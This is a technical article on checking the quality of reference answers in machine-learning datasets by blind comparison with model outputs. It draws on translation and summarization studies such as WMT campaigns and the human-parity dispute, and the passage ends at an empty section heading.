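# Checking Reference Answers by Blind Comparison with Model Outputs

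## Why reference answers need checking, and what a blind check is

Machine-learning systems that translate text, summarize documents or restore images usually learn from examples that pair an input with an answer somebody supplied, such as a professional translation, a written summary or a clean photograph. Engineers train the model to reproduce these reference answers, then grade it by how closely its outputs resemble them. Both practices assume that the reference answers are the best available, or at least better than what the model would produce by itself. That was a fair assumption for early systems, but it needs checking for current ones. The direct way to check it is a blind check, in which raters compare reference answers with model outputs, without labels, and say which they prefer.

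*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a training method of that name, gives an example from Chinese-to-English translation. The Chinese sentence says, roughly, that Michel Martelly, then Haiti's president, has won a place on Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council (CEP) for the fifth time in four years. The dataset's human answer is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which tells very little to a reader who doesn't know the abbreviation. ALMA-13B-LoRA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, wrote of Martelly's "fifth time being selected by the Provisional Electoral Council (CEP)". OpenAI's GPT-4 also gave the full name, and kept the mention of Haiti. Xu and colleagues concluded that the human translation was flawed because it leaves out information that both models kept.

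The human answer here is a *reference*, the answer that a dataset treats as correct for an input. It is often called a "gold answer" or "ground truth". A *demonstration* is a reference that a person made by performing the task so that a model could copy it. A professional's translation for a training set is a demonstration, but a clean photograph used as the reference for image restoration is not, because nobody performed the restoration. The *training target* is the output that training pushes the model to reproduce. It is usually the reference, but developers can substitute something else. An *imitation objective* is a training loss that falls as the model's output gets closer to the reference. The Martelly sentence comes from FLORES-200, a translation dataset that supplied part of ALMA's training data, so a flaw in its references matters for both training and scoring.

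### What the training loss rewards

For text, the usual imitation objective is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the reference, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $y$ as the answer to $x$. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over the reference's tokens:

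$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At each position, the model receives the input and the reference up to that point, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the reference's next token. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this as the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers further train a general language model on expert demonstrations.

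Suppose that for the first word of the Martelly sentence, a model gives "This" a probability of 0.90 and "It" a probability of 0.05. The reference begins with "It", so the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the model had given "It" 0.95, the loss would have been about 0.05. The loss depends only on the probability of "It", so it would be the same if the model had given the 0.90 to "banana" instead of "This". *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the same loss as a comparison with a target that gives probability 1 to the reference's token and 0 to every other token. This target treats the reference's token as correct even when it is a mistake, and treats all other tokens as equally wrong, including synonyms and improvements.

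*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) argues that the loss used to train models on human summaries does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms, and that it gives the model an incentive to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones.

Over a whole dataset, the loss does allow for variety. If half the translators write "It is" and half write "This is", the loss is lowest when the model splits its probability evenly between them. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives the general result that, up to a constant, the loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of references to the distribution of model outputs, which is lowest when the two are the same. A model at that minimum makes the reference writers' mistakes exactly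 as often as they do. Training can't simply disregard the bad references, because the loss has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the model gives even one reference a probability of zero.

Kang and Hashimoto read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset that uses news headlines as reference summaries, and found that 35% contained facts absent from the text the model would be given. One ended in "Thursday" although its text named no day. The headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines that followed from the text, so a model could lower its loss a good deal by learning to invent such details.

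*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classical optimality of log-likelihood applies to training from scratch. In fine-tuning, the model has already learned a good deal about the task, while the references may be long and noisy. In that situation, the model's own answer also has a real chance of being better than the reference.

### Why scores against the reference cannot expose a bad one

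The usual test scores also can't show that an output is better than its reference. BLEU, the best-known score for translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with the reference. For images, pixel error averages the squared difference between output and reference over all pixels. A reference scored against itself gets a perfect score on either measure. An output that improves on the reference has to differ from it, and differences can lower its score but never raise it. For example, GPT-4's version of the Martelly sentence overlaps less with the reference because it uses the words "Provisional Electoral Council", which are part of why Xu and colleagues preferred it.

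Adding references helps only to a point. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, argues that these tasks allow far more good outputs than a handful of references can cover, and that comparing outputs with references becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended.

Learned metrics are more flexible. They are neural networks that predict a human rating from the source, the output and the reference, so in principle they could detect when a reference contradicts its source. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested whether they do by replacing names in human-corrected reference translations with other names of the same type (the painter Vicente Siso became Pablo Picasso) and scoring the same machine translations against the clean and corrupted versions. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL, the most robust metrics in the test, gave the higher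 score with the corrupted reference on 27% and 23% of segments, respectively. At the lightest level of swapping, which is the realistic case because most real references with a name error contain just one, the figures rose to 38% and 30%.

A flawed reference shows up only when somebody judges it on the same terms as the model outputs. WMT, the yearly machine translation competition, has done this in its MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) campaigns, in which raters mark each translation error with a category and a severity, and treat the human reference as one more competing system. Kim and colleagues found that the reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error.

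### The procedure in five steps

A *reference audit* is a blind comparison that a team runs to learn whether its references are good enough to train on. Its main technique is *blind insertion*, in which raters see the reference as one more candidate, unlabeled and in a random position. The comparisons Stiennon and colleagues ran at OpenAI are a convenient model for the outline.

1. Sample items. The team draws inputs from the dataset along with their references. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary of their own.
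2. Add comparators. A *comparator* is any candidate set against the reference: a model output, a simple baseline or a second human answer. The OpenAI group took summaries from the current model, from the version it started from and from various baselines.
3. Hide the labels. Nothing on the screen tells the rater which candidate came from the dataset, so nobody can defer to the human answer because it is human. Listening and video tests use hidden references too, partly as a check on the raters.
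4. Collect preferences. For each pair the rater picks the better answer, or declares a tie if the rules allow one. The share of items on which raters prefer the comparator to the reference is the comparator's *win rate*, and any report of it has to state how it treats ties.
5. Read the losses. Somebody goes back through the comparisons that the reference lost, with the input alongside, and works out why it lost each one.

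Unlike an overlap score, a win rate can show that raters prefer a model's outputs to the references. Without ties, a win rate of 50% means parity. In the OpenAI study, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, won 61% of its comparisons with the Reddit references, while a model ten times its size, trained to copy such references, won 43%. But the preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and raters may have liked some of these for their length alone. Controlling for length lowered the models' win rates by about five percentage points.

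### What a lost comparison leaves open

When a reference loses, either the reference is flawed or the rater is wrong, and the win rate does not reveal which. A little algebra makes the problem exact. Let $q$ be the share of items on which the comparator really is better. Let $s$ be the probability that a rater picks the comparator on those items, and $f$ the probability that a rater picks it on the others, where the reference is better. Leaving ties aside, the win rate is

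$$W = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

A win rate of 60% can mean that the comparator is better on 60% of items and the raters never err ($q = 0.6$, $s = 1$, $f = 0$). It can also mean that the comparator is better on only 20% of items, and that the raters correctly prefer it on all of those but wrongly prefer it on half of the rest ($0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$). The team should replace its references in the first case and its raters in the second. Collecting more items makes $W$ more precise but doesn't separate the three unknowns, so the procedure needs its fifth step.

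An *automatic judge*, a language model or learned metric that stands in for human raters, can be wrong in this lopsided way. *Reference-free metrics* score an output without consulting the reference, so they can also be used to score the reference itself. However, *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues that they favour outputs resembling those of their underlying models and are biased against human writing. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that when such metrics were used to choose among 80,063 machine-translated candidates, they scored fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations.

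Xu and colleagues' win rates come from two metrics of this kind, not from human judges. When translating into English, ALMA beat the FLORES-200 reference on 73% of sentences by one metric and 60% by the other. When translating out of English, it won on 42% and 35%, and the references had the higher average score on both metrics.

The way FLORES was built may explain part of that gap. Goyal, Gao and colleagues took all its sentences from English-language Wikimedia sites and had professionals translate them into the other languages, as they describe in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021). FLORES-200, introduced in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), extends the same design to 204 languages. In a Chinese-to-English test, then, the "reference" is the original text and the "source" is a translation of it. Anything the Chinese translator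 added or misunderstood will look like an omission or an error in the English reference. Goyal and colleagues knew that their non-English sources were translations, and guessed that the effect would be marginal for languages that machines still translated badly. Chinese and German, two of the languages that Xu and colleagues tested, are not in that group.

The Martelly sentence looks like a case of this. FLORES usually takes three to five consecutive sentences from an article, so the council's full name may well have appeared in a neighbouring sentence. The Chinese also seems to have the facts wrong. *A Look at the New Provisional Electoral Council*, published in February 2015 by the Washington research centre CEPR, describes a council whose members are nominated by civil-society groups and ratified by the president. It counts the council formed that January as the fourth since Martelly took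 office in 2011. The FLORES sentence differs by one, but its English clearly means that this was the fifth council of Martelly's presidency, not that he had joined it five times. The translator apparently misread the phrase, and both models then translated the misreading faithfully.

A rater relying only on the Chinese would reasonably choose GPT-4's sentence, while one who followed Haitian politics might well choose the reference. Either way, the Chinese sentence and the reference are a bad training pair because their meanings differ. The mistake is in the Chinese, so a rater who assumes the source is correct can't find it.

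## Setting up the comparison and hiding the reference

One bad pair, like the Martelly sentence, is weak evidence about the rest of its dataset. To estimate how often references lose, a team has to compare many of them with model outputs, and small choices in the set-up can change the result by several percentage points.

### Which references to sample

The sample should come at random from the references that the model will train on, after any filtering, because filters change the average quality. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Their reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries raters will prefer, later gave an average kept summary odds of about 1.6 to 1 of being preferred to an average discarded one. An audit of the unfiltered posts would have made their training set look worse than it was.

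A model trained on the references may have memorized them, and raters would then compare a reference with a near copy of itself. Setting aside a random slice of the data before training avoids this. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5% of their 123,169 posts, so the held-out summaries came from the same forums and passed the same filters as the ones the models were trained on.

Most datasets mix references from several origins, and a random sample can miss the small ones. More than half of the Reddit posts came from the forum r/relationships, while r/Cooking supplied 114. A random sample of 400 would contain about 217 posts from r/relationships and probably none from r/Cooking. Stratified sampling solves this by drawing a set number from each origin. In translation, useful strata include the agency or website that supplied the pair, the pair's date, and which of the two texts is the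 original. The last matters because the trouble with the Martelly pair began with a source that was itself a translation.

Because a stratified sample over-represents small origins, the overall win rate needs weights:

$$W = \sum_h p_h W_h$$

Here $p_h$ is the share of the training set that comes from origin $h$, and $W_h$ is the comparator's win rate there. Suppose 90% of a dataset is web-scraped and 10% is professional work, and a team samples 200 items from each. If the comparator wins 60% of the web items and 30% of the professional ones, its overall win rate is 57%. Pooling the 400 items without weighting would give 45%, wrongly putting the comparator below 50%. The separate rates may be more useful in practice than the total, because a team can replace the web-scraped part and keep the rest.

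Test sets are convenient to audit because they are small and well documented, but they can differ from the training data in almost every respect. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes test texts that the organizers collected for the task and had people translate. All were originally written in the source language. The English news came only from opinion pieces, because these tend to use a more complex style. For news, speech and social media, the organizers picked documents that a model predicted would be hard to translate. An audit of such texts is useful to anyone who scores systems with those references, but it is a poor guide to a training set of older, easier web text with translations of unknown origin.

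### What to set against the reference

Comparing the references with a strong model's outputs informs the training decision most directly. If the model beats the references on most items, its outputs may be better training targets. Teams should use human ratings to identify a strong model. In WMT25, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. A team that chose its comparator by automatic score would have picked a weaker model, which would have made its references look better.

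The comparator also needs the information that the reference's author had. For the Czech speech recordings in WMT25, participants received the videos and uncorrected automatic transcripts, but the people who wrote the Ukrainian and German references first corrected the transcripts by watching the videos. If one of these references wins, the better transcript may be the reason.

Comparing the reference with a simple baseline can reveal a problem with the reference that the strength of modern models can't explain. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary.

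A second human answer, written for the same input by someone who hasn't seen the reference, helps separate the limits of human work from the faults of one dataset. If the second answer beats the reference, the likely cause is the dataset's writers or their instructions. If both human answers lose to the model by similar margins, either the model is better at the task or the raters like something about machine output. WMT's 2024 English–German campaign had two references. Kim and colleagues looked at the 288 segments where raters had marked no errors in one reference, and found that the other had at least one marked error in 215 of them. Most of those errors were avoidable, since another translator had translated the same text without them.

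The last useful comparator is a damaged copy of the reference, which provides a *control item*, a comparison whose right answer is known beforehand. Kim and colleagues damaged references by scrambling characters, swapping names and reversing the meaning of a sentence, among other changes. They showed native speakers 300 pairs of clean and damaged versions for each of three language pairs, with the source and in random order. The raters preferred the clean version in 99.8% of cases and called the rest ties.

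That shows the raters were paying attention, but a good model output rarely differs from a reference so crudely. In a harder test, Stiennon and colleagues asked some raters to improve summaries with small edits, then had others compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. The second group preferred the edited version about 85% of the time. Some of the edits may not have been improvements, but 85% is probably closer than 99.8% to how reliably raters notice the differences that matter in an audit.

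### Removing clues to the source

Raters may still favour the human answer or mark it down when its label is hidden, because any systematic difference between references and model outputs can reveal the source. Many of these differences are unrelated to quality.

Models split text into tokens in different ways, for example, and turning the tokens back into text can lose capital letters or alter punctuation. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries on CNN/DM, a dataset of news articles whose references are the bullet-point highlights from the news sites, they converted every model's output to lower case and then restored the capitals by rule. Their stated purpose was to even out differences in tokenization, but this step also removes a clue to where a summary came from. They also checked that reference summaries tokenized in different ways came out identical. An audit can run a similar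 check by putting one reference through every model's processing steps and comparing the results.

Normalization can hide flaws in the references by fixing them. If a tenth of a dataset's references lack capital letters, a model trained on them will learn to omit capitals about as often, but raters who see only the cleaned versions won't see the flaw. A team should count such flaws in the raw data before removing them from the comparison.

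Formatting is harder to even out. The CNN/DM references read like the bullet points they once were, so Stiennon and colleagues told raters to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences flowed. This reduces the penalty for choppy references, but raters can still recognize them. WMT's 2026 campaign had a stricter rule for documents with web or software markup. *In the Blind* explains that every translation had to contain exactly as many markup elements as its source. Only 62.6% of the paper's own machine translations of such documents passed. Such a rule is meant to keep texts aligned, but it also prevents a missing paragraph break from identifying a candidate.

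Length can reveal which answer is the reference, but it is also part of an answer's quality. Cutting every answer to the same length would damage some of them, so it is better to make the lengths overlap from the start, by asking the model for a certain length or choosing items where both candidates fall in the same range. The 24-to-48-token filter on the Reddit summaries left enough overlap for Stiennon and colleagues to estimate afterward what the win rate would have been at equal lengths. On CNN/DM, their Reddit-trained models wrote summaries about half as long as those of models trained on the news data, so the researchers judged direct comparison too difficult and had raters score each summary on a seven-point scale instead.

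Images can also give away which candidate is the reference. A reference photograph may have been compressed as a JPEG, which leaves a faint pattern of square blocks, while a model's output is saved directly to a lossless file. Exporting every candidate at the same size and in the same format makes the final step the same for all of them, but it can't remove blocks already in the picture. Cameras also write the date and the camera model into the file. A file name such as "gt_0412.png" may appear when a rater hovers over the picture, and a larger file may load visibly later than the one next to it.

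### Testing whether the blinding worked

Nobody can list every clue in advance, so an audit should also test whether raters can still identify the reference. The simplest way is to ask them which candidate they think came from the dataset. Auditors should ask this only after the raters have recorded all their preferences, or ask separate raters, because people who expect the question will start looking for signs of machine writing.

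Let $r$ be the share of comparisons in which the rater recognizes the reference, and assume that raters otherwise guess at random between two candidates. The share of correct guesses is then

$$A = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r), \quad\text{so}\quad r = 2A - 1$$

If the comparator's win rate is $W_{\text{blind}}$ when raters don't recognize the reference and $W_{\text{known}}$ when they do, the audit will measure

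$$W_{\text{obs}} = (1-r)\,W_{\text{blind}} + r\,W_{\text{known}}$$

Suppose raters correctly guess which answer is human 65% of the time, so $r$ is 0.3. If the comparator would win 60% of fully blind comparisons but 40% when raters know which answer is human, the audit will show a 54% win rate. A team can estimate $W_{\text{known}}$ by giving a separate group of raters the same pairs with labels.

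Raters' guesses may follow their preferences. Suppose raters can't tell which answer is which but assume that people write better than machines. They will name whichever answer they preferred as the human one. If the comparator's win rate is 35%, they will be right 65% of the time, as in the example above, even though the blinding is perfect. If its win rate is 60%, they will be right only 40% of the time, and a real leak could go unnoticed because the figure is so low.

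Pairs that the rater called a tie largely avoid this problem, since the rater has no preference that could influence the guess. Asking raters to explain their guesses also helps. If they mention odd spacing, the team can fix it before running the comparison again, but if they say an answer sounds like a chatbot, removing that style would mean rewriting the answer. The blinding is then only partial, and the team should publish the guessing accuracy next to the win rate.

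### Position, number of candidates and what the rater sees

Suppose raters who see no difference between two answers pick the left one 55% of the time. If the reference is always on the left, an equally good comparator will get a win rate of 45%, and adding more items won't correct this. HGGT, an image-restoration study, always put the original on the left. Randomizing positions for every rater and every item averages out this bias over the sample. The bias can still decide a single close comparison, so a team that wants to judge individual references should have at least two raters see each pair, in opposite orders.

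Raters can compare the reference with one candidate or with several. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs, and had raters state on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Pairs give a win rate directly, but the rater has to read or reread the source for each pair.

In *Cross-Document Event-Keyed Summarization*, Walden, Kuchmiichuk and colleagues (2024) mixed the reference with seven model summaries. Three raters scored all eight from 1 to 5, in random order and without knowing the sources, for 30 test items. Each rater gave 240 scores, which allowed seven comparisons with the reference per item. The design's weakness is that scores bunch near the top of the scale. Each rater's most common score was 4 or higher for every model and for the reference, which leaves little room to show that anything is better than a good reference. A single human text among seven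 machine texts may also stand out, especially if the models write alike. Adding a second human answer would make it less conspicuous.

In most tasks the rater should see the source. Without it, the rater can't judge *fidelity*, the answer's agreement with the source text or the real scene, and ends up comparing fluency or visual appeal instead. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post. The researchers found that this revealed ambiguities a rater might miss after reading the original.

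A single sentence may not give raters enough context, as in the Martelly case. WMT25 split whole documents into segments so that raters could judge each segment in context. In 2026, WMT had raters judge some translations against the video or screenshot that the text came from, rather than the text alone, which lets them catch errors in the source text.

*OTTER* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for restoring degraded images, showed the reference openly in a user study with 33 participants and 40 examples. Each screen had the clean reference, labelled as such, beside four restored versions marked A to D. The researchers hid the names of the methods and shuffled them for each participant and example. Participants scored fidelity and perceptual quality separately, from 1 to 5. The instructions defined fidelity as agreement with the reference in shape, detail, colour and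 brightness, so no output could beat the reference on that measure. Perceptual quality meant how clear and natural the image looked. An output could in principle have been better than the reference on this measure, but participants never scored the reference. On super-resolution, which enlarges an image and fills in the detail, OTTER averaged 4.04 for fidelity and 4.06 for perceptual quality, with no reference score for comparison.

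The layout suits Choi and colleagues' question of which method comes closest to the reference, but it can't test the reference itself. Adding an unlabelled copy as a fifth candidate would not be enough, because participants could identify it by matching it with the labelled one. A reference audit therefore has to omit the labelled copy. Participants would see the degraded input and choose among unlabelled candidates, including the clean image.

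### A single audit or a share of every batch

One audit is enough for a finished dataset and a single training decision. But a team that collects human comparisons for months has two reasons to keep including references. Its models improve, so references that beat the January model may lose to the June one. Rating standards may also change as raters gain experience or new people join.

Stiennon and colleagues guarded against the change in standards, which they call labeler drift, by including in most batches comparisons between the references and their supervised baseline, a model trained only to copy reference summaries. If both sides of a comparison stay the same and the win rate moves, the raters must have changed. They report that the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

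According to the published label counts, raters compared references with six supervised models, of several sizes and versions, over the course of the project. A better baseline would win more often even if the raters' standards stayed the same, so the check should use one frozen model throughout. The items should be new each time, because raters may remember old ones.

The same label counts show how much of the work went into reference comparisons. The group trained four successive rounds of reward models, each on all the labels collected so far. Subtracting each round's totals from the next gives the labels that were new:

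| Labels added for | Involving a reference | All labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5,404 | 10,790 | 50% |
| Second round | 15,629 | 31,124 | 50% |
| Third round | 2,656 | 5,231 | 51% |
| Fourth round | 4,553 | 17,564 | 26% |
| Total | 28,242 | 64,709 | 44% |

About three quarters of the reference comparisons were against supervised baselines. The share fell in the fourth round mainly because Stiennon and colleagues added more than 8,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries from the same preference-trained model. They write that they had no systematic plan for which models to sample, so their mix of comparisons is not a recommendation.

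A drift check needs far fewer labels. With $m$ baseline-versus-reference comparisons in each of two batches, the standard error of the difference between the batches' win rates is at most about $\sqrt{0.5/m}$. That is 5 percentage points for 200 comparisons and 10 points for 50. In batches of 2,000, using a tenth of the comparisons for the check would be enough to notice a shift of 10 points, but not one of 3. The check would also miss a change that affects both sides equally. For example, if raters become stricter about invented facts, and the baseline invents them as often as the references do, the win rate may not change.

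### How WMT enters the reference as a competitor

WMT repeats the comparison every year with new texts and systems. The organizers collect source texts, have people translate them, and give participants only the sources. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that they had 60 systems to evaluate that year, made up of 36 submissions and 24 sets of translations that they had collected themselves from language models and online translation services. They couldn't afford human ratings for all of them, so they typically chose 18 per language pair. They used automatic scores to pick the best eight "constrained" systems, which had to keep to limits set by the organizers, and then filled the other places with the best remaining systems.

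Professional raters then judge the human reference by the same scheme they use for the systems' translations. For most language pairs in 2025, they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. For two pairs, they used MQM instead.

The result is a rank, not a win rate. In the 2024 English–German campaign, the two references came sixth and ninth of 19. If five companies entered almost the same system and it was slightly better than a reference, the reference would drop five places instead of one, but its win rate against each system would be the same as if only one had entered. For a training decision, comparing the reference with one chosen system is more informative than its rank.

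The procedure doesn't require a human-written reference. In 2026, ten of WMT's language pairs had no human reference, so *In the Blind* built substitutes by using automatic metrics to choose among machine translations. It entered them in the competition as PseudoRef, and human raters scored them along with the other systems. The substitutes scored about as well as the strongest systems where the selection had kept a translation from a frontier model, but up to 17 ESA points lower where it had not. These scores came out only after the references were finished, whereas a team that plans to train on its references would want the scores before training.

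## Choosing the raters and the question they answer

A reference can win or lose against the same model output depending on who compares them and which question they answer. The best-documented example is a dispute over machine translation that began in March 2018, when Microsoft researchers announced that their Chinese-to-English system translated news as well as professional translators.

### The dispute over human parity

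Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity to mean that people's scores for machine and human translations did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence from WMT's 2017 test set with one English translation, and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, not significantly different from the 68.5 for human translations that the researchers had ordered from a vendor.

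Hassan and colleagues also included WMT's published reference in the comparison, because it was known to contain errors. It averaged 62.1, significantly below the system's score. If they had used only that reference, they could have reported that the system was clearly better.

A weakness of their definition of parity is that careless raters make it easier to meet. Noise in the scores hides real differences, and an undetected difference counts as parity.

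Two groups re-tested the claim later that year on the data Microsoft had released. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, hired professional translators with at least three years' experience and showed them the machine's translation next to the vendor's. Some also saw the Chinese and chose the version that better expressed its meaning, while others saw only the two English texts and chose the better English. Each translator judged single sentences in random order as well as whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. The last column below leaves out ties.

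| Question and unit | Machine preferred | Tie | Human preferred | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | 54% |
| Meaning, articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | 42% |
| Better English, sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | 38% |
| Better English, articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | 31% |

The machine's lead in the top row is not significant, so professional translators judging single sentences for meaning agreed with Microsoft's crowd workers. In the other three rows, the human translation is significantly ahead. A team auditing the same references could therefore have reported a win rate anywhere from 31% to 54%, depending on the question and the unit of text.

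Raters can miss inconsistencies between sentences unless they read the sentences together. In one article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Microsoft's system translated each sentence in isolation, so it had no way to keep the name consistent. Current language models can take in a whole article, so the gap between the sentence and article results may be smaller for them, but raters still need to see the whole article to find out.

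Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared raters with different expertise. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers, who could see the neighbouring Chinese sentences, ranked the human translation against Microsoft's and Google's machine translations. The statistical model TrueSkill turned the rankings into scores. The human translation scored 2.25 to Microsoft's 1.20 among the translators, and 1.32 to 0.94 among the researchers, where the difference was not significant.

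The translators also agreed with each other more. Toral and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

Here $P(A)$ is the share of comparisons on which two raters agree, and $P(E)$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.254 for the translators and 0.130 for the researchers. If chance agreement were one in three, the translators would have agreed on about 50% of comparisons and the researchers on about 42%. Since even the professionals agreed only about half the time, one expert's opinion of one reference is weak evidence.

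The two groups differed in native language as well as training. All three researchers were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two translators was a native speaker of English. Läubli and colleagues suspected that native speakers of the source language rate literal translations, which machines tend to produce, more favorably. Five raters are too few to separate this possible effect from that of professional experience.

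Toral and colleagues found another reason for the 2018 result. About half of the test sentences were originally written in English, and WMT had translated them into Chinese, as it had with the Martelly sentence. The human translation had no lead on these sentences.

The two groups then combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). One of the researchers read several translations of each of 150 sentences without knowing where each translation came from, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine translations and 81 of the human ones. Only one person did the reading, but the results are more direct evidence than a preference because others can check the errors.

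The same exercise included a second human translation, which the vendor had edited heavily to make it read well. This translation dropped meaningful words in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine and 22 for the first human translation. Professional translators preferred its articles to the machine's by 61% to 18% when judging the English, but by only 50% to 41% when judging meaning, a difference that was not statistically significant. If raters had judged only the English, these references would have easily passed the audit, and a model trained on them would have learned to omit content.

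### Crowd workers and professionals on the same texts

The parity re-tests changed several things at once. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, came closer to separating the raters from the question. They took translations from WMT's 2020 competition, including human ones, and collected three new sets of ratings. Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 to 6, six professional translators used the same scale, and six other professionals marked errors under MQM. Two of the human translations moved a long way:

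| Ratings | Second human reference, Chinese–English | Paraphrased reference, English–German |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own campaign | 9th of 9 | 10th of 10 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 7th of 10 | 5th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 2nd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |
| Professionals, MQM | 2nd of 10 | 3rd of 10 |

In the bottom two rows, only other human translations rank above the reference. The two middle rows use the same scale, so the difference between them comes mostly from the raters, although the professionals also gave three ratings per segment and the crowd workers gave one. Switching from a scale to marking errors changed neither rank, so the choice of raters mattered more than the form of the question for deciding whether references beat models overall.

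The form of the question also matters for single items. The professionals' scale ratings and the MQM scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 across segments, so a team deciding which references to replace could get quite different lists from the two methods.

Linguists produced the paraphrased reference by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues took its low ranks as a sign that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. But WMT's raters for English–German were researchers and translators, and they ranked the paraphrase last, so the preference for literal translation apparently isn't limited to amateurs.

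WMT's Chinese–English raters had the further disadvantage of not seeing the Chinese. They compared each translation with another human translation instead. That method is unsuitable for a reference audit because a reference scores better when it resembles the other translation.

The case for expert raters is somewhat circular. Freitag and colleagues treated the professionals' MQM scores as the standard, so wherever the crowd disagreed, it was counted as wrong. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk likewise assumed that professional translations were still better, and looked for a test sensitive enough to show it. In the experts' favour, they can point to particular mistakes that a sceptic can verify, such as a translation that gives one app three names.

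### Who noticed the better human translation

*Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (Zouhar, Kloudová et al., 2023) tested whether different groups could recognize an unusually good reference. WMT already had three agency translations of some English news articles into Czech. Two translators who also work on translation theory added a fourth. One drafted and the other criticized until neither could suggest an improvement. The researchers called the result an "optimal reference translation".

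Eleven annotators (four professional translators, three translation students and four people who were neither) rated all four versions, in shuffled order, from 0 to 6. They gave separate ratings for spelling, terminology, grammar, meaning, style, suitability for Czech readers and overall quality. As a group, they rated the optimal version highest on all seven.

The higher a group's average rating, the less the optimal version could stand out. Ratings averaged 5.0 among the professionals, 5.3 among the students and 5.8 among the non-translators. Everybody rated all four versions equally often, so even if the non-translators had given the optimal version a perfect 6 every time, the other three would have averaged 5.73, only 0.27 points lower. The gap could have been as large as 1.33 points among the professionals.

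One article mentions an Indian government body that oversees import taxes. A translation agency's version changed these to export levies and contained several other mistakes. A professional translator gave the segment 2 out of 6 overall, while three non-translators gave it 6, 6 and 5. One of the three corrected the export mistake and still gave the segment a 6.

Annotators agreed more about bad translations than about good ones. The average correlation between two annotators' ratings was 0.50 for the worst agency version and 0.13 for the optimal one. As references get better, each rating gives an auditor less information, so more raters are needed.

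In the few segments where an agency version beat the optimal one, Zouhar and colleagues mostly blamed the annotators. Their judgement was not independent, because one of them had co-written the optimal version, which does contain errors. For example, an English article about a border dispute says that Chinese troops tried to lay a road. The optimal Czech version mistranslates "road" as "railway", while two of the three agency versions translate it correctly.

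Zouhar and colleagues concluded that only people with substantial translation experience should judge translations of this quality, though they said the expense may not be worthwhile for readers who don't scrutinize a text. That exception is hard to apply to training data, because most users of a translation system can't read the source and won't catch a mistake the model learned from its references. It makes sense to have experts judge fidelity and to ask ordinary readers only whether a text is clear and pleasant to read.

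The reference that expert readers prefer also isn't necessarily the best one for every purpose. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) used the same four Czech versions to score machine translations automatically. The scores matched human judgements slightly better with the best agency version (an average correlation of 0.154) than with the optimal one (0.147). The optimal version often restructured sentences, which made it harder for the metrics to match it with a literal machine translation.

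### One preference, separate ratings or marked errors

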